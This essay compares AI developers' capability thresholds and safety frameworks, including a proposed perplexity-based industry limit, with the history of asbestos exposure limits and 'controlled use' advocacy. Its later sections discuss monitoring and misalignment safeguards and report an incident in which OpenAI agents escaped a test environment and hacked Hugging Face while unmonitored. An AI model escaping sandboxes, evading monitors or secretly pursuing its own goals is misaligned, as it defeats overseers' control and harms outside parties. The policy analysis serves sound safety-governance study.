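OpenAI uses two capability levels for each danger it tracks. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as one that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and Critical capability as one that could open "unprecedented new pathways". A model at High needs safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the High level for cyberattacks as vague and the Critical level as extremely high. The High level depends on a model automating the work, but according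 to this critique, a model might make human attackers far more productive well before that.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels (CCLs), the levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without measures to reduce that risk. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safety and security measures before a model reaches a CCL, and its process includes an explicit decision about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

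### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be, whatever the cause. Koessler and her co-authors give examples from older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI developer could similarly rule that releasing a model must not raise the chance of a given disaster by more than a stated amount.

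A capability threshold describes only what a model can do. Harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well everyone else is prepared, so capability is an imperfect proxy for risk. But capability is much easier to test than risk, and Koessler and colleagues advise companies to base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds for now. They recommend setting risk thresholds first and using those to set the capability thresholds.

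According to the paper, stating the acceptable risk in advance makes it harder for a company to persuade itself afterwards that whatever risk it took was acceptable. It also allows the same standard for different dangers, whereas separate capability thresholds might unintentionally tolerate more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. However, estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a company that must keep its estimated risk below a limit has a motive to produce low estimates. Somebody also has to weigh benefits against harms, and the paper argues that regulators are the most legitimate people to do so.

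Their paper also classifies capability thresholds as a type of risk acceptance criterion. Such thresholds "essentially define conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead". The activity may proceed if the model is below the threshold, or if it is above it and the company has put adequate safeguards in place. The paper's description of these policies is neutral, but it fits the controlled use of asbestos equally well.

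Anyone can use the Rochdale formula to turn an asbestos exposure limit into an estimate of extra lung cancer deaths. No comparable formula exists for the phrase "significantly help" in CB-1, so nobody can calculate how much risk that threshold allows.

Until 2026, Anthropic promised something like a risk threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company to measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels", although the policy's summary gives no figure. Version 3.4 instead requires the company to explain why it believes a model's benefits justify its risks.

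### How the definitions have changed

Companies have revised their thresholds several times since 2023. The table leaves out changes that affect only the safeguards. "Looser" means a model can do more before it reaches a threshold. The last column is an interpretation of the wording, because developers rarely describe a change as tightening or loosening.

| Date | Change | Stated reason | Effect |
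|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic stops treating a model's ability to copy itself and operate independently as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards | At the levels first considered, the ability did not require them | Looser |
| October 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for AI research | Such models could bring rapid, unpredictable advances | Tighter |
| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes | To clarify which abilities need more than its existing safeguards | Tighter |
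| April 2025 | OpenAI moves persuasion out of its framework | Persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm | Looser |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind sharpens its CCL definitions | To pick out the threats that need the strictest governance | Unclear |
| February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its whole policy | The overall risk depends on several developers | Mixed |
| April 2026 | Anthropic specifies that doubling refers to AI progress and not to researchers' productivity | Readers could take the old wording either way | Looser than the other reading |
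| April 2026 | Google DeepMind adds Tracked Capability Levels in some domains | To add a further level alongside the CCLs | Probably tighter |
| May 2026 | Anthropic redefines its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | To fit the threat it has in mind more closely | Mixed |
| July 2026 | Anthropic excludes cases in which AI research is faster because of AI but overall progress is not speeding up | Only acceleration would point to runaway progress | Looser |

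Developers tightened their frameworks mostly by adding thresholds for dangers not previously covered, and loosened them mostly by redrawing or removing existing thresholds. The clearest removal is persuasion, which OpenAI now handles through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's reasoning unconvincing. He quoted the first version's Critical level, at which a model could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. He accepted that many of the remedies lie with society as a whole, but thought OpenAI should still track the danger.

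The May 2026 change is harder to classify. In March 2025 the equivalent threshold covered models that could "substantially uplift" a state programme. The newer wording extends to any well-funded team, but it requires the model to be able to stand in for a world-class specialist, which seems a higher bar than giving substantial help.

The July change also means that the threshold depends on the observed pace of AI progress, not on how much AI tools contribute to it. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual pace as easy gains ran out, but AI tools kept it at the usual pace. The tools would have doubled the pace of progress, but the threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic argues that a steady trend gives no particular reason to expect runaway acceleration, which the threshold is meant to detect. It concedes that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

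The removal of the entry-level research threshold was the most awkwardly timed change. From March 2025 Anthropic had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of its junior AI researchers. On 10 February 2026 it was finding this threshold increasingly difficult to rule out. Two weeks later Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, and version 3.4 has no threshold at that level. The remaining research threshold requires a model that could replace the entire research staff, or a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic notes that it might be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

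A critic could reasonably say that the company removed a limit just as its models were reaching it. In the company's defence, the old threshold mainly required it to show that a model would not secretly pursue goals of its own. The new sabotage threshold covers that danger and requires only that sabotage be plausible, which may be an easier condition to meet. So the change loosened the definition for research, but it did not clearly reduce the scrutiny of sabotage.

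OpenAI's conclusion about Astra in August 2026 points the other way, because the company applied its highest level to a model it wanted to release. But within two weeks OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Most of the framework dated from December 2023, and OpenAI had concluded that it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. The next idea OpenAI published, in November, was a limit that would apply to every developer.

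### A shared limit based on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a common measure of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI gets most of its ability from being trained to predict a very large body of text. A model that predicts text better should therefore be more capable, and developers could use the quality of its predictions to set limits.

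A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every possible next one. Its log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, is:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores mean better predictions. The third column of the table below converts OpenAI's scores into a typical probability, e to the power of minus the score. This assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

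| Log-perplexity | Model | Typical probability given to the right token | Abilities OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% | Reliable step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | A recent model | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Not yet reached | about 50% | "Further transformative capabilities", not specified |

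OpenAI took these measurements on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross the first until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects current ways of checking a model's behaviour to work less well as scores improve. He also warns that AI could speed up advances in training as soon as 2027, and that monitoring may not keep pace.

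Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common* noted that Pachocki's proposal for industry AI limits gave no initial limit or date. The proposal also does not specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report relayed by IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). No other developer had publicly signed up when he published it.

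The Vanguard USA (2026) summarises the weaknesses that Pachocki himself lists in the measure. Training and test data differ between developers. A score does not translate directly into the ability to do particular tasks, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Letting a model reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity.

That last weakness is serious because perplexity measures pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training then teaches the model to reason and follow instructions. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in OpenAI's own figures, although almost three years separate them. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, so a limit on perplexity alone would have barely registered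 it. thezvi still welcomed the measure as one of several, since pretraining has begun to improve quickly again.

Comparing companies is another difficulty. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their score per token. Suppose two models predict the same 100-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 104:

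- A model that splits the passage into 130 tokens scores 104 ÷ 130 = 0.80.
- A model that splits it into 160 tokens scores 104 ÷ 160 = 0.65.

The second model would seem to have passed the window that worries Pachocki, even though it understands the text no better. Dividing by words would give both models 1.04. OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment was easy and that they had not yet made a specific proposal. Davidmanheim complained that a company seeking a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting.

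In the comments on that post, Zach Stein-Perlman objected that a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities the developer cared about. He preferred limits on computing power, partly because research would keep producing better training methods even while models stayed under a cap. Davidmanheim thought perplexity was harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agreed that a limit covering only pretraining was not enough.

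On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles based on the idea. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for evolving limits on how smart AI may become relative to people, because people might be unable to control even a well-behaved system if it were far beyond their understanding. It also calls for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman consider perplexity, alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for these thresholds, and think the conditions for passing the first should focus on whether people can still monitor the models. They did not name a number either. Altman added that the limits "can increase over time", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

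### Dust limits and capability thresholds side by side

Producers had a large part in writing both the asbestos limits and the AI thresholds. A government adopted the British asbestos standard of 1968, but none has adopted the developers' thresholds. Pachocki's proposal is closer to the 1968 standard in this respect, since it would turn one company's measure into a rule for an industry.

Both cases also rely on company data. Turner & Newall supplied the Rochdale records, and OpenAI's scores come from its own unpublished code. But the 1968 committee left out a known cancer risk, while AI developers are guessing at harms that mostly have not happened. Their mistakes are more excusable, but outsiders have fewer ways to correct them.

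Capability thresholds follow harm more closely than most asbestos limits did, because AI developers start from a possible disaster and work backwards, whereas the 1931 benchmark started from the conditions of an existing job. But thresholds still depend on what developers can feasibly measure. OpenAI tracks only measurable risks, a rule that might have excluded asbestos dust in 1930, when nobody was counting fibres. Perplexity is easy to measure but does not distinguish dangerous capabilities from others, just as the old American count of dust particles did not distinguish asbestos fibres from other dust.

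Asbestos limits only fell, whereas AI developers have both raised and lowered their capability thresholds within three years. OpenAI proposes shared limits that would loosen as confidence in safeguards grows. That could be reasonable if there is good evidence that the safeguards work, but the asbestos industry also believed for years that better ventilation had solved its problem.

Asbestos dust limits also differ from capability thresholds in that they applied to a by-product of manufacturing, not to the product itself. A factory could halve its dust and sell as much cement sheet as before, with no loss to customers. An AI developer can't remove the dangerous part of a capability in the same way, because attackers and paying customers use the same skill.

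In practice, existing thresholds call for safeguards meant to reduce misuse, but they do not require developers to remove the dangerous capability. Misuse corresponds to asbestos dust, and the safeguards correspond to ventilation. A company can keep improving its models, just as an asbestos company could keep increasing its output as long as it stayed within the dust limit.

A common perplexity limit, by contrast, would restrict how capable the product could become until the monitoring was ready. The nearest equivalent for asbestos would be a cap on the tonnage mined, which no exposure limit ever imposed. A perplexity limit would also cost developers far more than a filter does, which gives them a stronger reason to argue over where to set it.

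## How exposure limits justified continued mining and export

Exposure limits did not cap output, and they no longer applied once the fibre was exported. A producer whose mill met the limit could therefore answer calls for a ban by saying that asbestos harms people only when handled carelessly. *Chrysophiles versus Chrysophobes* (Tweedale and McCulloch, 2004), a history of the dispute over white asbestos, describes the British industry making this case to the government's Advisory Committee on Asbestos in 1976. Companies claimed they could keep producing white and brown asbestos as long as dust stayed within certain thresholds.

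The limits also treated white asbestos as milder than blue. From 1969 Britain allowed ten times as much white asbestos dust as blue, and the controls that blue asbestos needed made it uneconomic. The British industry had already stopped importing blue asbestos by then. White asbestos was the main product left on the market, and companies had begun to sell it as the milder fibre. In 1968 Turner & Newall assured a worried customer that white asbestos "has not been similarly implicated" in mesothelioma.

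### The argument and its strongest form

Defenders of controlled use make four claims and draw a conclusion from them:

1. White asbestos (chrysotile) is much less dangerous than the amphiboles, blue and brown.
2. Below a certain dose, the risk from white asbestos is negligible.
3. People can keep to that dose wherever they make or use the product.
4. The substitutes are no safer.
5. A ban is therefore unjustified.

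The argument requires that people can keep their exposure below the safe dose, because a safe dose protects only those who stay below it. The claim about substitutes is unnecessary, since nobody needs to replace a harmless product.

Nolan and Schachtman made a forceful version of this argument in August 2026, when the EPA, the US environmental regulator, was gathering information on asbestos already in buildings and products. They write in *Submission to the EPA’s Request for Additional Information* (2026) that "the scientific evidence overwhelmingly supports the safe use of chrysotile". They point out that mines stopped selling brown asbestos in 1992 and blue in 1997, and that the American limit of 0.1 f/ml is 120 times lower than the 1971 limit. Most or all of the studies that regulators rely on followed people who started work before 1971, often with exposure to amphiboles as well, so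 on this view regulators are condemning today's product on evidence about a different product that was used in much dustier conditions.

Nolan and Schachtman can also show that the other side has exaggerated. In 1978 two American research institutes predicted that past asbestos exposure would cause two million premature cancer deaths over 30 years. They assumed that every exposed worker ran the same risk as an insulator, who breathed heavy dust that included amphiboles. Far fewer deaths occurred. In 1991 an appeals court overturned the EPA's first attempt at a ban, partly because of its cost. By the EPA's own estimate, banning asbestos shingles would cost $23 million to $34 million and save 0.32 lives, or $72 million to $106 million per life saved.

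### White asbestos against blue and brown

The best evidence for a difference between the fibres came from outside the industry. In 2000 Hodgson and Darnton, two statisticians at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, compared death rates across many groups of asbestos workers. They estimated that blue asbestos was about 500 times as potent as white in causing mesothelioma. For lung cancer, they estimated that the amphiboles were 10 to 50 times as potent as white, with much more uncertainty.

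There is also a plausible mechanism, which *Health risk of chrysotile revisited* (Bernstein et al., 2013) describes at length. The International Chrysotile Association, which represents producers, funded the review. A chrysotile fibre is a rolled-up sheet with a layer of magnesium on the outside. When a macrophage, a cell that clears debris from the lung, engulfs the fibre, the cell's acid dissolves the magnesium, and the fibre breaks into pieces that the lung can remove. An amphibole fibre is a solid rod with silica on the outside, so it resists the acid and stays in the lung.

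It is less clear how fast white asbestos (chrysotile) breaks down. Based on one experiment in the review, a chrysotile fibre was estimated to dissolve in acid in about 33 hours, compared with nine months for tremolite, an amphibole. But that test used acid at pH 1.2 to imitate the stomach, and the inside of a macrophage is much less acidic, at pH 4 to 4.5. Another team soaked fibres at pH 4.5 for 24 weeks and recovered about 30% of the chrysotile by weight and about 75% of the brown asbestos. White asbestos does seem to break down faster, but over weeks or months, and a worker inhales new fibres every day.

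A less potent fibre can still cause a large share of the disease if people use far more of it. Nolan and Schachtman report that amphiboles made up about 6.6% of American asbestos consumption in 1979, which leaves 93.4% for white. Suppose that every tonne put the same amount of fibre into people's lungs. White asbestos would then account for these shares of the harm:

- Lung cancer, if amphiboles are 10 times as potent: 93.4 ÷ (93.4 + 6.6 × 10) = 59%.
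- Lung cancer, if amphiboles are 50 times as potent: 93.4 ÷ (93.4 + 6.6 × 50) = 22%.
- Mesothelioma, if amphiboles are 500 times as potent: 93.4 ÷ (93.4 + 6.6 × 500) = 3%.

So the potency gap largely rules out white asbestos as a cause of mesothelioma, but not of lung cancer. Nolan and Schachtman concentrate on mesothelioma, citing three groups of American workers exposed to white asbestos. Mesothelioma caused 3 of the 2,002 deaths in these groups, slightly below the rate of one in 600 for American men. That rate would predict 3.3 deaths, but with numbers this small, three deaths would be unsurprising if the workers' true risk were anywhere from about a fifth of the average to about two and a half times the average. The average also includes many men who worked with asbestos, so it does not show the risk for unexposed men. Most of the 2,002 deaths came from a textile plant in South Carolina,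 where a 2007 follow-up found about twice as many lung cancer deaths as expected.

Tweedale and McCulloch describe early evidence that chrysotile could cause mesothelioma. Doctors found the disease among Canadian chrysotile miners and among American workers, although the United States had imported very little amphibole before the 1940s. Defenders of chrysotile could reply that it often naturally contains traces of tremolite, which might have caused these cancers. That may be biologically correct, but it makes little difference to buyers, because the tremolite comes mixed with the chrysotile.

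Brown asbestos from the mine at Penge in South Africa always contained some blue, and manufacturers in the Eastern bloc added blue asbestos to cement to make up for the poor quality of Russian white asbestos. Studies of "chrysotile workers" (white asbestos) and "amosite workers" (brown) therefore often followed people who had also breathed blue asbestos.

By 1976 the International Agency for Research on Cancer had judged all types of asbestos carcinogenic. An earlier working group, which included industry representatives, had been more cautious. Participants at a 1988 conference at Harvard judged the danger from asbestos in buildings negligible, while those at a 1990 conference in New York judged it serious. The two groups stayed away from each other's meetings.

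J.C. Wagner's 1960 paper linked mesothelioma to the South African mines, and in the 1970s his team in Wales produced the disease in rats that had inhaled chrysotile. By the late 1980s, however, he was arguing that contaminating amphiboles, not chrysotile, caused it in people. Documents that emerged in American litigation later showed that Owens-Illinois, which faced claims over insulation it had once sold, had paid him as a consultant from 1986, eventually more than $300,000. The payments give good reason to discount his later opinions, but they don't refute the claim that chrysotile is less potent, which Hodgson and Darnton supported with mortality data unconnected to him.

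### A dose with no detectable risk

Bernstein and colleagues accept that heavy and prolonged exposure to chrysotile can cause lung cancer, but claim that low exposures "do not present a detectable risk to health". A study can detect such a risk only if it follows enough people.

By the Rochdale formula, 50 years at 0.1 f/ml would raise a man's chance of dying of lung cancer from 5% to 5.25%. Suppose researchers follow a group of such men until all of them have died:

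- Among 2,000 men, they would expect 100 lung cancer deaths without asbestos. Exposure adds 5, while chance alone typically moves the total by about 10.
- Among 32,000 men, they would expect 1,600. Exposure adds 80, while chance typically moves the total by about 40.

Only the larger study would be reasonably likely to detect the effect, and even there a slight difference in smoking habits could hide or mimic it. The South Carolina study covered 1,841 deaths in total. If white asbestos is less potent than the Rochdale formula implies, a study would have to be larger still. A risk can therefore be real even when studies cannot detect it, though in this case it is fairly small.

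At 0.1 f/ml the claim of negligible risk is at least arguable. Mesothelioma aside, the extra deaths are well below the 1% or 2% that Peto found acceptable. But the industry was already making the claim when the limit was 2 f/ml, twenty times higher, and Peto estimated extra deaths at about 10%. Its argument for continued mining and export was much the same at both limits.

Nolan and Schachtman date the modern period of controlled use in America from 1994, when the exposure limit reached 0.1 f/ml. Mesothelioma takes so long to appear that a typical case caused by exposure in 1994 would not be expected until about 2034. Nolan and Schachtman credit controlled use with the fall in American mesothelioma since the 1990s. But by their own figures, American asbestos consumption has dropped by 99.95% since 1979, to about 300 tons a year, so the American record is not evidence that controlled use would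 be safe in a country that uses hundreds of thousands of tonnes.

### Keeping to the dose outside the factory

Nolan and Schachtman write that controlled use is feasible and has been "happening for a long time in many parts of the world". Defenders usually add that modern chrysotile goes into high-density products, such as cement sheets and pipes, which lock the fibre in. That is a fair point about a sheet lying on a roof, but sawing through it releases fibre, and an exposure limit protects builders only if somebody measures the dust and has the power to stop the work. A self-employed roofer, or a family repairing its own house, has no employer to measure the dust or stop the work.

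The case for exporting to poor countries relied on benefits as well as safety. Asbestos-cement pipes carry clean water cheaply. In *Exporting an Epidemic*, an investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the Canadian epidemiologist J. Corbett McDonald said that rebuilding Haiti without asbestos would cost much more, and that the health effects of chrysotile would be "trivial, if any". But this estimate of harm assumes good control, and poor countries have fewer inspectors to enforce it.

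Some critics of controlled use have cited Canada's own record. *Canadas Asbestos Legacy at Home and Abroad* (2011) notes that Canadians were dying of mesothelioma under a national standard that amounted to controlled use. It adds that Sweden, which had some of the world's strongest workplace protections, had banned asbestos after deciding that it could not control exposure. The deaths are the weaker evidence, because most of those people would have inhaled the dust decades earlier under looser standards. Sweden's decision is stronger evidence, since its regulators were as well placed as any to make the controls work.

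Brian Gibson, who advised the South African asbestos company Everite Building Products for 20 years, later admitted that controlled use was nonsense, according to the IBAS article *Canadian Asbestos*.

### Whether the substitutes are safer

Nolan and Schachtman compare asbestos substitutes to margarine, which people once ate for their health, though some varieties turned out to be worse than butter. They say there is little or no evidence that the substitutes are safer, and they want the EPA to evaluate them before it bans anything.

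Defenders of controlled use are right that a replacement can be dangerous. Experts at a World Health Organization workshop in Lyon in November 2005 rated some substitute fibres a high hazard and others a low one, and said they lacked the data to judge several more. Regulators should therefore check each replacement, but these findings don't show that replacements as a group are as bad as asbestos, and missing evidence about a new fibre doesn't cancel the evidence of thousands of deaths from an old one. Many replacements, such as plastic or iron pipes, clay tiles and steel sheets, are not respirable fibres.

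### The producers' institutes and their money

Much of the research used to defend white asbestos (chrysotile) came from Quebec, which mined 80% of Canada's asbestos when Canada held 40% of the world chrysotile market. In 1966 the Quebec Asbestos Mining Association launched an Institute of Occupational and Environmental Health in Montreal. *The needs of industry*, an article by the British law firm Hodge Jones & Allen, quotes the institute's founding purpose, which was to be independent of universities and governments so that its policy "can be determined by the needs of the industry". By 1972 the association had spent over $2 million on research.

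The institute gave about half that sum, $1 million, to the epidemiology department at McGill University, where McDonald began a very large study of Quebec's miners. He denied that the institute was an industry initiative, but Tweedale and McCulloch say the association's own papers contradict him. The law firm also objects to his use of an instrument that counted particles, not fibres, to estimate past exposure. As at Rochdale, overestimating the dust would make white asbestos look safer than it was.

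The association used the research to contrast the supposedly good health of Canada's miners, protected by "responsible use", with the terrible health record of American insulators, and to argue that the miners had breathed pure chrysotile while the insulators had breathed a mixture. In private its members were less confident. Minutes of a March 1968 meeting in the Bahamas record the view that the three types of asbestos "are in the same boat".

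In December 1970 American producers formed the Asbestos Information Association at the New York headquarters of Johns-Manville, the country's largest asbestos company. Within a year it had a budget of almost $300,000 to monitor medical conferences and papers and plan responses. One proposal was to smear Irving Selikoff, the physician who had studied the insulators, and then "start to tell the chrysotile story and discredit other fibers".

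In 1984 the Canadian government joined the Quebec government and the mine owners in setting up the Asbestos Institute, later the Chrysotile Institute, to promote "the safe use of chrysotile asbestos in Canada and throughout the world". The International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *The Asbestos War* puts the institute's income from 1984 to 2001 at $54 million, with equal shares from the two governments and the industry, so taxpayers paid $36 million. Quebec's unions also took part in founding the institute, according to *How We Beat Asbestos* (2019), an article in the Canadian policy magazine CCPA Monitor. Controlled use offered unions in mining towns safer work without the loss of the mine.

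In 1997 the federal government signed a memorandum with the producers in support of their "responsible-use policy". The Canadian Public Health Association, in a position paper critical of the industry, describes the memorandum as a commitment to help producers deal with importing countries. A customer abroad could now hear the same argument from a company, a trade union, a research institute and the government of a rich democracy without realising how closely the four were connected.

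Baur and Frank (2021), in *Ongoing downplaying of the carcinogenicity of chrysotile asbestos by vested interests*, argue that this kind of promotion has undermined the World Health Organization's campaign to end asbestos use. Claimants' lawyers have also paid expert witnesses and historians, including McCulloch, but the Quebec producers funded both the studies and the institutes that publicised the results.

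### Findings that companies withheld

Funding research also let companies withhold results. In 1936 Johns-Manville and several other American firms commissioned animal experiments from the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, on the condition that the firms would decide what to publish. In 1943 the laboratory's director, Leroy Gardner, reported lung tumours in most of a small group of mice that had inhaled asbestos over a long period. He thought the experiment too small to settle the question and wanted to run a better one. After he died in 1946, the sponsors insisted that the published account leave out the tumours, and it appeared without them in 1951.

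Bernstein and colleagues cite that 1951 paper, by Vorwald and others, as an example of early work with crude dust measurements. Their criticism of the measurements is fair, since the laboratory stirred up dust with a rotating paddle. But the published paper did not mention that the mice had developed tumours.

In Canada, doctors identified the first cases of mesothelioma and lung cancer among chrysotile miners in the late 1940s, and the industry suppressed the evidence. This case is more damaging to the controlled-use argument because producers later advertised the good health of chrysotile miners.

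South African companies faced a similar problem after Wagner's 1960 paper. The Pneumoconiosis Research Unit in Johannesburg, funded by the industry and the government, surveyed people in the asbestos districts and found disease among residents who had never worked in a mine or mill. McCulloch describes how the industry kept the survey from being published. An exposure limit for workers would not have protected those residents, so the findings were evidence against controlled use as well as against the safety of blue asbestos.

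Together, these cases are a reason to give the industry's surviving evidence less weight. When a sponsor can withhold bad results, the published studies will look more reassuring than the full set. Outsiders cannot correct for this because they do not know how many results are missing.

### The International Labour Organization's convention

In 1986 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency where governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, adopted its Asbestos Convention, No. 162. Countries that ratify it must set exposure limits and review them as knowledge advances. They must prohibit blue asbestos and, with some exceptions, the spraying of any asbestos. They must also require employers to replace asbestos with something less harmful, or ban it fully or partly, where this is necessary for workers' health and technically practicable.

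This text regulated white asbestos without prohibiting it, so producers could present the text as international approval of controlled use. But it also required governments to replace asbestos where they could, which strengthened the case for a ban as replacements became available.

In June 2006, the ILO's annual conference resolved that the most effective ways to protect workers were to end the future use of asbestos and to properly manage the asbestos already in place. It added that countries should not use its asbestos convention to provide "a justification for, or endorsement of, the continued use of asbestos". The resolution does not bind governments, and the text of the convention did not change.

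### Refusals under the Rotterdam Convention

The Rotterdam Convention, in force since 2004, covers international trade in hazardous chemicals. Its Annex III lists substances subject to "prior informed consent": exporters must provide information about the hazard, and each importing country decides whether to accept shipments. A listing does not ban a substance. The amphiboles are already listed.

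White asbestos is not listed under the Rotterdam Convention, although the parties agreed in 2006 that it meets all the criteria, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). The parties list substances by consensus, so a few objectors can prevent a listing. According to RightOnCanada's *Rotterdam Convention in crisis, say civil society groups* (2013), that year's refusal to list white asbestos was the fourth. The six meetings since then have also ended without a listing, bringing the total to ten in May 2025.

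The objectors have changed over time. The table combines reports from Insurance Journal (2011), The Irish Times (*Alarm as some nations block move on asbestos*), Laurie Kazan-Allen of IBAS (*UN Convention Defiled*, 2023) and the daily bulletin *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights* (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025).

| Meeting | Countries reported as opposing the listing |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Vietnam |
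| 2013 | Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine, Zimbabwe, India, Vietnam |
| 2023 | Russia, Kazakhstan, Zimbabwe, India, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan |
| 2025 | Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, India, Belarus, Laos |

Canada and Ukraine had both switched from opposing listing to supporting it by 2023. Brazil, which still mines asbestos, spoke in favour of listing in 2025, as did more than 30 other delegations. Zimbabwe asked to postpone the question until new evidence appeared.

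At the 2025 meeting, Russia and Kyrgyzstan said there was no evidence that chrysotile was harmful. This claim goes well beyond the case for controlled use, whose defenders accept that chrysotile is dangerous at high doses and propose to manage the danger. It also contradicts the review that the producers' association funded. Other objectors cited jobs and the trade's importance to their economies. The Chrysotile Association, an industry body, urged delegates to "not be carried away by rhetoric" and said that high-density products had shown no adverse effects. An international alliance of chrysotile unions said that its members knew how to use the fibre safely.

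Anyone who sincerely believes in controlled use has reason to support the listing, because users need to know that the dust is dangerous in order to control it, and a listing would ensure that their governments knew. The best reply is that a listing works like a ban in practice because it scares off buyers. Several countries made a similar complaint about pesticides at the same meeting, saying that private certification bodies treat listed chemicals as forbidden. But if buyers would stop buying once they were informed, the trade depends partly on keeping them uninformed.

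Solidar Suisse, a Swiss aid organisation, and some unions told the meeting that the asbestos lobby cites the failure to list chrysotile to argue that people can use it safely and to avoid health labels. If so, the countries that block the listing help create the evidence their exporters cite.

Efforts to change the rule have also failed. In 2023 a group of countries proposed a new annex for chemicals that lacked consensus, which would be listed by a vote of the countries that joined the annex. The proposal won 92 of 132 votes, short of the three-quarters majority of 99 it needed. The 40 parties that did not support it in the secret ballot far outnumbered the 21 delegations, led by asbestos interests, that Kazan-Allen blames. Some of the opposition came from governments that valued consensus for its own sake.

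Two years later Kazakhstan proposed that the parties drop any item left unresolved after three ordinary meetings. This would have removed white asbestos from the agenda unless somebody reintroduced it with updated data. Allan and colleagues report that several opponents suggested voting instead on any chemical that had failed three times. Kazakhstan withdrew its proposal, and the parties put white asbestos on the provisional agenda of their next meeting.

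## What an AI developer must do when a model reaches a threshold

Some AI safety frameworks go further on paper than asbestos exposure limits did, because they contain rules that could halt a model's training. How much those rules require depends on their exact wording, which the developers control.

### Safeguards at each stage

The latest published version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework seems to be from April 2025. For a model at the High level, it requires security controls during development and protection against misuse before release. A model that is High in cyberattack ability also needs safeguards against misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, before OpenAI's own staff use it on a large scale. OpenAI requires this because such a model might get past the sandboxes (isolated test environments) and monitors it needs to track every other risk.

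OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. It gives no number for "sufficiently". The Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

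OpenAI's practice has since gone beyond this text. In July 2026 its agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated it. OpenAI then made monitoring mandatory during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its most capable models, which took about 20% more computing power. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it was training frontier models without live internet access and requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release. But OpenAI wrote there only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which is weaker than the April 2025 procedure.

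Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists two sets of safeguards for each threshold. The first is what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and the second is what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the second set unilaterally.

At CB-1, the lower of the two weapons thresholds, Anthropic's promises nearly match its recommendations to the industry. It promises to maintain its existing protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which include filters on dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. At CB-2, it promises protections at least as strong across more kinds of use. But it recommends that the industry adopt considerably stricter protections at CB-2, so that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to get around the filters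 reliably or cause a catastrophe with a stolen model. Anthropic thinks this probably requires roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic could therefore keep its own promises at CB-2 and still fall short of the protections it believes are needed.

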